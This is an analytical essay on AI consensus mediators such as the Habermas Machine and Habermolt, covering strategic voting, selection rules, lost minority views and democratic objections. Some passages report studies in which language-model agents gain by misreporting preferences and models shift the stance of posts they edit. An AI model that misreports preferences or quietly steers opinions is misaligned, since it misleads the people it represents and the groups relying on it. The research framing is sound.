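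Voters might find it too hard to work out which lie would help them. *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* (Menton and Singh, 2012) studies how much computation this takes. The difficulty is unlikely to protect small groups, because there are only 24 ways to rank four finalists, and anyone who knows the other ballots can try them all. For larger elections, the documentation of SVVAMP, a software package for simulating manipulation, describes a fast algorithm that finds how many voters a coalition needs, to within one voter.

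The better protection is that members write in private and don't see one another's rankings before they vote, so they don't know enough to manipulate the result. The two voters in the nine-ballot example would need to know that A was about to win and that C could beat A. This protection weakens when the same people use the system repeatedly, or when an organised group compares notes. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with 5 to 21 voters and limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for them to manipulate and instant runoff comparatively hard. Citing this work, Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that people may likewise learn how to influence the Habermas Machine without understanding how it works.

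Exaggerating in writing takes even less knowledge. A participant can overstate their view every time and hope that it helps.

The developers don't claim to have solved this. In the 2024 article, Tessler and colleagues list strategic extremism among the faults of ordinary deliberation, but say their own system requires participants who are willing to contribute in good faith. The 2026 paper states that the system assumes sincere input. That assumption is reasonable for paid volunteers whose answers will not change any policy, but much less so for contract negotiations and conflict resolution, which the 2024 article suggests as applications, because negotiators often conceal how much they would concede.

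### Whether a predicted ranking dampens or amplifies a lie

In the simulated elections, the reward model predicts each person's ballot from what they wrote, and this could weaken a lie or strengthen it.

Pretending to hold a strong opinion would have less effect if people who sincerely hold strong opinions tend to accept compromises. The reward model learned from participants who had little reason to lie. If those who demanded a total ban still ranked partial bans fairly high, the model will predict the same for someone who only pretends to want a total ban.

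A false opinion would sway the result more if a small change in wording reversed several close predictions, because each prediction counts as a full vote. It also influences the drafts, so the group may never see the compromise it would have chosen.

The critique round may give people another reason to pretend to disagree with the majority. In the trials' revised statements, each minority member had about 38% more weight than each majority member. This is an average over apparently sincere participants, so it doesn't show that a pretended objection would get the same extra weight.

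Researchers could test these effects by replaying old sessions. DeepMind has published the trials' questions, opinions and ratings, but not the Chinchilla models, so outside researchers would have to train their own. They would rewrite one member's opinion to be more extreme, leave everything else unchanged and run the system again many times, since the drafts vary by chance. The position scores from the trials give a measure of the effect:

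$$\text{leverage}=\frac{p(s')-p(s)}{p(o_i')-p(o_i)}$$

Here $o_i$ and $o_i'$ are the original and exaggerated opinions, and $s$ and $s'$ are the winning statements they lead to. If the statement were an average of five opinions, leverage would be 0.2. The system is dampening the exaggeration if leverage falls as the exaggeration grows, and amplifying it if leverage rises.

Researchers could give the false opinion only to the generator in one run and only to the reward model in another to see which responds more. But leverage measures only how far the statement moves. To find out whether lying gets people a statement they prefer, researchers would also need people who hold the original opinion to compare the statements produced from the honest and false opinions, without knowing which is which.

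People may also choose lies that researchers wouldn't think of, so a trial with real incentives would be more informative. Participants would first record their views privately. In the treatment groups, one member would then receive a bonus that depended on how closely the final statement matched their private record. In control groups, one member would receive the same bonus regardless of the statement. Comparing the two sets of groups would show how much the members offered the conditional bonus gained and how much the others lost. Repeating the task over several questions would show whether people get better at misreporting.

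No published study of a consensus mediator appears to have run either test. The Habermas Machine trials can't substitute for them, because the only bonuses they report for influencing the outcome went to the human mediators. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call for red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, and for research into what rational strategic behaviour would look like.

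### When AI agents take part for people

Strategic behaviour could become easier if people send AI agents in their place. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) trained language models to stand in for participants in DeepMind's consensus procedure, typically in groups of three to five. The mediator was again a fine-tuned Chinchilla. According to *Habermolt*, an agent in this study represents a person faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with that person. By that standard, an agent that faithfully represents a strategic person has to be strategic too.

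*Habermolt* reports on a public platform of the same name, which had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions by May 2026. Each agent can read everyone's opinions, write its own candidate statement and rank all the candidates, and the Schulze method picks the winner. This removes much of the uncertainty that protects the Habermas Machine from misreporting. Users can also connect agents that run elsewhere, with any model and any instructions, so the platform has no way to detect whether an owner has told an agent to represent them or to win.

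The researchers worried that agents would write statements to win instead of to represent their users, so they compared the platform's method with nine others on ten deliberations. Two language models judged whether each agent's user would prefer a method's statement to one written in a single step by a language model. The platform's statements won 62% of the clear verdicts from one judge and 93% from the other. When a central model wrote the candidates and the agents only ranked them, the statements won 14% to 36%. Letting the same agents write and vote therefore did no visible harm. But the platform's statements had developed over weeks, while the alternatives came from a single round, and the researchers didn't instruct any agent to manipulate the result.

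There is some evidence that language models can benefit from misreporting their preferences. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had agents submit preferences to procedures that match participants with partners. Under the Boston mechanism, which gives priority to first choices, agents that often misreported in some of the set-ups were likely to get a partner they liked at least as much as the one they would have got by reporting truthfully. Under EADA, a more complicated rule, misreporting often left agents worse off. The researchers couldn't tell whether those agents had misunderstood the rule or reasoned too elaborately about strategy. The agents knew everyone's preferences, and this part of the analysis was exploratory.

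Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have designed a more direct test for voting. A language model receives its assigned preferences, the other ballots and the voting rule. A program then checks every possible ballot to see whether the model found a false one that serves those preferences better than an honest ballot would. Running the 600 elections on four models with four kinds of prompt would produce 9,600 responses. The paper gives only baseline calculations, with no results for language models, and its five voting rules don't include the Schulze method.

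An agent can also misreport without anyone intending it. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users had an average text-embedding similarity of 0.745 to others in the same deliberation (1 would mean identical), compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without consultation began with the same phrase. This suggests that the language model's tendencies were replacing some of what users thought, although only 33 opinions came from interviews. Users rarely corrected these texts. Of the 91 people whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one.

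### Possible remedies

Some rules give people less reason to exaggerate. *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making* (2016) studies groups of three who bargain by majority vote. Suppose the members want 2, 5 and 9, and the current proposal is 9. The person who wants 2 proposes 5, which wins by two votes to one. Any further move would bring the proposal closer to only one member, so the group stops at 5, the middle position. If the third person claimed to want 20, the middle position would still be 5, whereas the mean would rise from 5.33 to 9, the number that person actually wants.

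The paper proves that bargaining truthfully is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by deviating if everyone else is truthful. But the proof relies on measuring distances between opinions and finding positions that lie between them. This works for a budget or a speed limit, but a consensus statement can combine several demands and reasons, so there may be no obvious midpoint between two statements.

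Operators could instead look for insincere opinions. If someone's ranking of the finalists differs sharply from the reward model's prediction, their written opinion may have been false, but it may also have been badly worded, or the model may have misinterpreted it. Penalising mismatches would therefore punish people whose writing the model handles poorly. The penalties could also create new reasons to lie. For example, the 2022 filter on Community Notes excluded raters who disagreed too often with the eventual labels, which rewarded guessing the outcome.

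Letting people correct their predicted rankings, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest, would help sincere participants, but it would also let strategic ones see how the system had interpreted their opinions and enter false rankings directly.

Paying for honesty is difficult because nobody can observe a person's true opinion. An operator could pay a bonus when the ranking predicted from someone's text matches the ranking they later submit. That would discourage people from exaggerating in writing and then ranking honestly, but a participant who told the same lie in both places would still collect the bonus.

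## What these selection methods favour and what they suppress

Even if a reward model predicts every response correctly and everybody answers honestly, the winning statement may be of little use. Suppose five people each give two statements a score out of seven. One is "This matters and needs more study", and the other proposes a concrete policy.

| | Vague statement | Concrete policy |
|---|---|---|
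| Scores | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 7, 7, 7, 2, 1 |
| Mean | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Product | 3,125 | 686 |
| Minimum | 5 | 1 |

The vague statement wins under all three objectives, although three people strongly want the policy. It would also have counted as a success in DeepMind's 2022 study, which treated "somewhat agree" (a score of 5) as support when identifying unanimous groups.

The cap on ratings puts concrete proposals at a disadvantage. If everyone rates a vague statement 5 on a scale of 1 to 7, a supporter can rate a concrete policy only two points higher, while an opponent can rate it four points lower. If supporters give the policy 7 and opponents give it 1, more than two thirds of the group must support it before its mean rating exceeds 5. It needs about 83% support if statements are ranked by the product of their ratings, and a single opponent defeats it if they are ranked by their lowest rating.

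With rankings, the policy wins in this example because three of the five people rank it first. But a vague statement can also win. If two people want policy A, two want policy B and one wants policy C, and all five rank the vague statement second, it beats A and B by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1 in head-to-head comparisons. Under the proportional veto core, the result depends on the mix of drafts the generator writes. If it writes only versions of the two statements in the table, the policy's two opponents can block the policy once more than 60% of the drafts are vague.

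The problem grows with group size. If 10% of people would object to a given detail, a random group of five has a 59% chance of having no objectors, but a random group of 100 has almost no chance.

Designers can penalise vagueness, as PROSE does. In the example, PROSE's full one-point penalty would lower everybody's score for the vague statement to 4. The policy would then have the higher mean, even if its two opponents also scored it a point lower (4.4 against 4.0), but it would still lose under the product and the minimum. A slate of two can include both statements. Fish and colleagues' procedure would first choose the policy for its three supporters, then search for the best statement for the other two.

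*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that commitments to equal voice, mutual respect and reasoned justification can clash with people's preference for validation and for avoiding conflict. A reward model trained on endorsement learns to satisfy that preference too. The paper recommends measuring the quality of a deliberation instead of its users' satisfaction.

### What generated summaries leave out

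Selection methods can only choose from the statements a model generates, so it matters what language models omit when they summarize many opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries by 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. In a closer study of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each from people in the US and asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. A small model trained on human judgments then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

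Every model's summaries represented self-described minorities less well than other participants. On the model's scale, the gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, which is about 0.6 and 0.2 of a point on the human raters' five-point scale (one point equals 0.125 on the model's scale).

The researchers also used text embeddings to find unusual opinions. On tariffs, they searched separately among supporters, opponents and neutral participants, which picked out people who held a common position for an uncommon reason, such as one participant who supported tariffs because they would restart conversations about race. Unusual opinions scored 0.03 lower on average for tariffs and 0.04 lower for AI, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002. The summaries therefore tended to lose unusual reasons as well as minority positions.

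The gaps are fairly small, and the scoring model is imperfect. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, much better than the roughly 0.20 of the best general-purpose model used as a judge, but it could still be underrating how well summaries cover unusual texts. Some omissions are also reasonable. One unusual opinion came from somebody who used AI to help ferment kombucha, which a summary of 1,000 opinions can safely leave out. People who feel they are in a minority are also sometimes mistaken. Some of them had written only that they were unsure about tariffs, which was a common response.

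These were summaries, which are supposed to report the whole range of opinion. A consensus statement is meant to leave out some of what divides people, so it may omit more. However, the researchers did not select among drafts by predicted endorsement. The Habermas Machine trials did, and minorities kept at least their proportional weight, though the groups had no more than five people.

There is less evidence about lost detail. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models to raise perspectives missing from a policy discussion. The student delegates who tried it found it useful overall, but one complained that the generated questions were very general and sometimes repeated the group's own. Lost intensity is even harder to assess. A summary can describe somebody's position accurately without showing that they care about it more than anything else under discussion, and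 a score for how well the text represents their opinion may not reflect that omission.

### People whose opinions are harder to predict

A draft that includes a minority's demands can still lose if the reward model fails to predict that the minority would like it. *The Empty Chair* cites evidence that language models tend to predict the opinions of minority groups less accurately, and warns that generated perspectives can create a false sense of representation.

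If a reward model predicts some members' preferences less accurately than others', it can reverse the result of a simulated election. Suppose that three members of a group prefer statement A and two prefer statement B. If the model predicts each person's preference correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, A wins about 87% of the time. If its accuracy falls to 65% for A's three supporters but stays at 95% for B's, A wins only 32% of the time.

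Nobody has published figures on the size of this difference for a consensus system. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, the Habermas Machine's training sample of 2,110 people in the UK was reasonably representative but included too few people over 65. It is somewhat reassuring that the machine did about as well with the demographically representative citizens' assembly. However, an average over the assembly could hide poor predictions for a small part of it, and the researchers call for targeted tests of different subgroups. They also suggest that the system ask people clarifying questions when it is uncertain about their preferences. This would help people who had left something out, but not those for whom its predictions are confident but wrong.

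### When the mediator leans to one side

A language model can also change the opinions it passes on. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored the stance of each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Every model shifted the stance of posts on at least some topics. One version of Gemma 3 made posts more favourable on every topic in the main test except atheism.

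A model's stated opinions are a poor predictor of these shifts. The correlation between the opinions the models expressed and the changes they made was only 0.41, and on atheism the two went in opposite directions. Instructions also matter. When the researchers tested X's feature for explaining posts, Grok supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights, and they traced this to a single guideline in X's instructions.

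To see how a small shift could affect a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of social influence. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion and their neighbours' opinions as the AI presents them:

$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i x_i(0)+(1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f(x_j(t)), \qquad f(x)=mx+(1-m)\nu$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is how stubborn person $i$ is, $W_{ij}$ is how much person $j$ influences them, $\nu$ is the position towards which the AI pulls every text, and $m$ is the share of the original stance that survives each edit. If everybody starts at 0.5, with $\lambda = 0.2$, $m = 0.9$ and $\nu = 0.8$, a single edit moves a text to 0.53. But people respond to the edited texts, and the AI edits their responses, so opinions settle at about 0.59, nearly three times as far from the starting point as a single edit moves a text.

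These results come from mathematics and simulations of social networks, not from trials on people. A consensus mediator differs because members can rank and criticise its statements, and the Habermas Machine trials showed no clear effect of this kind. But reranking can't remove a lean that all the drafts share. The risk may be greater if an operator combines the statements of small groups in stages, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose for 1,000 people. With the numbers above, three stages would move a text from 0.5 to 0.58.

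### Objections from democratic theory

Deliberative democracy is the theory that collective decisions gain legitimacy from public reasoning among free and equal citizens. Some scholars of the theory object to the Habermas Machine for reasons that more accurate predictions would not resolve.

*Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (Volpe, 2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions the nature of the agreement that a consensus generator produces. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises Volpe's argument as saying that Habermas treats consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not as the goal of deliberation. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) reads Habermas similarly. On this reading, participants must be open to reaching agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their positions, but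 a discussion doesn't fail if they end up disagreeing. Habermas has called consensus "unattainable".

The machine's procedure always ends with a group statement. A member who rejects both the initial and the revised version can only pick the one they dislike less.

Palomo Hernández also argues that the choice of what to maximise and how to combine people's views builds a particular idea of democracy into the system. He criticises the designers' conception of fairness as utilitarian, citing the 2022 model's use of the mean. This criticism fits the Habermas Machine less well because that system combines rankings. His broader point applies to both systems. They search for a text that satisfies the preferences people have already expressed, whereas deliberation should give people a chance to consider what their preferences ought to be.

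He extends the argument to the agenda, which DeepMind's researchers set with the help of a language model. He argues that in a democracy, participants should decide what is open to debate, including the procedure itself. He concedes that the machine could work equally well on questions that participants had chosen.

Other critics object that the machine replaces the exchange between citizens. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating. He thinks the machine removes the disagreements and emotional reactions that help people understand one another's values. He also points out that the trials measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to respect or trust one another.

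In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) see the machine as part of a wider tendency to treat political problems as technical ones. According to Zaghouani, they argue that this tendency takes the politics out of decisions and bypasses the organisations that connect citizens to government.

### How far the developers' reply succeeds

Tessler, Evans and colleagues reply by defining common ground more broadly, as the propositions people accept for the purposes of a discussion, whether or not they deeply believe them. A statement can therefore record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and leave the disagreement to a later vote or negotiation. The researchers also describe "meta-consensus", in which people accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, even if they don't fully agree with its content.

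Recording disagreement would answer much of Volpe's objection. In the opening example, a statement could record that three members want the policy and two oppose it, with both sides' reasons. All five could accept this as accurate, and it would be more informative than a call for further study.

A system trained on endorsement may not select a statement that accurately describes where the group agrees and disagrees. Its training data show which statements people agreed with or preferred, and someone can think a statement is accurate but dislike the space it gives to their opponents. To select for accuracy, developers would need to ask participants, for example, whether the statement correctly describes the group's views, and train the reward model on the answers.

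Meta-consensus is a weaker answer to Palomo Hernández. People have good reason to accept an outcome on these grounds only if the process is fair, and unequal prediction would be a reason to doubt that it is. In surveys after the trials, participants said that they had influenced the outcome a majority of the time and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is encouraging, but the statements had no practical consequences, so the surveys don't show that people would accept a binding decision they disliked. Accepting a decision also doesn't mean sharing the belief behind it, so a statement that begins "We believe" would misrepresent members who accept it only because the process was fair.

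Tessler, Evans and colleagues have a better reply, which is that people can inspect the system's rule for combining predictions and change it, for example to give minorities more influence. A chatbot prompted to write a consensus offers no such control. Palomo Hernández's argument is a good reason to let participants choose the question and the rule, which they did not do in the trials. It is not a reason to reject this voting procedure in particular, because any voting procedure builds in some idea of democracy.

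In their reply, the researchers acknowledge that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely absent when participants never meet, and that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice without mutual trust. But they say that participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, and that a process open to far more people also includes some who would otherwise have no say. The survey responses partly answer Sætra's question about whether people come to understand opposing views, but they don't address respect or trust.

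The two sides differ less about how to use such a tool. Sætra accepts that technology might be able to optimise consensus-finding and wants AI to complement human discussion. A group could argue face to face first, then use the tool only to draft its conclusions. The group would lose some of the speed and privacy that the developers value, but its members would have heard one another's reasons directly.

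### One statement or several, and a record of dissent

Whether a system publishes one statement or several strongly affects which views it suppresses. A slate of several statements suits a report to a legislature or the start of a negotiation, where readers need to know which positions people hold. It can't replace a contract or a joint declaration, because its statements may contradict one another. A short slate can still leave out the views of small groups.

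If the group needs a single statement, it can publish the dissent alongside it, most simply by showing the ratings. A reader who sees 7, 7, 7, 2, 1 next to a policy knows that it has strong support and strong opposition, while 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 indicates mild agreement. Community Notes doesn't show most readers a note that divides raters, so they can't tell that a dispute exists. In a small group, even anonymous ratings may reveal who objected, so members should agree in advance on what to publish.

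Ratings don't explain why people object. Zaghouani proposes that every candidate statement include at least one minority criticism and a line that names any unresolved conflict of values. Participants could also challenge clauses that misrepresent them. In choosing between candidates, the system would consider predicted endorsement along with other measures, including a penalty for leaving out important criticisms:

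$$\text{Erasure}(s)=\sum_{x}\text{sal}(x)\left(1-\max_{c\in s}\text{sim}(c,x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is a criticism that somebody has flagged as important, $\text{sal}(x)$ is its weight, and $\text{sim}(c,x)$ is its similarity to clause $c$ of statement $s$. Suppose the policy's two opponents each make a criticism with a weight of 1. If the vague statement's closest clause to each criticism has a similarity of 0.2, the statement's erasure score is 1.6. A statement whose closest clause to each criticism has a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.2.

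Penalising the erasure of objections would give the system a reason to keep them even when they lower predicted endorsement. Zaghouani presents the framework as a blueprint to test and reports no results from participants. Similarity is a rough measure of whether a criticism has been kept, because a clause that dismisses the criticism can closely resemble it. The weights on endorsement and erasure also affect how much dissent survives, so Zaghouani proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on limits for these weights beforehand.

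Who words the dissent also matters. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups, each with three members in senior roles and one in a junior role. In one condition, the junior member could send objections privately to an AI, which paraphrased them and posted them as its own. The AI also posted counterarguments it had generated, so the others couldn't tell which objections came from a person. Junior members took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. When the AI posted only counterarguments it had generated, the atmosphere and satisfaction improved.

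These were live discussions with an imposed hierarchy, so the result may not carry over to a written dissent published after a vote. But the result is a reason not to assume that people feel better represented when a machine presents their views for them. Dissenters could instead write their own note or approve a generated one, and decide whether to sign it.
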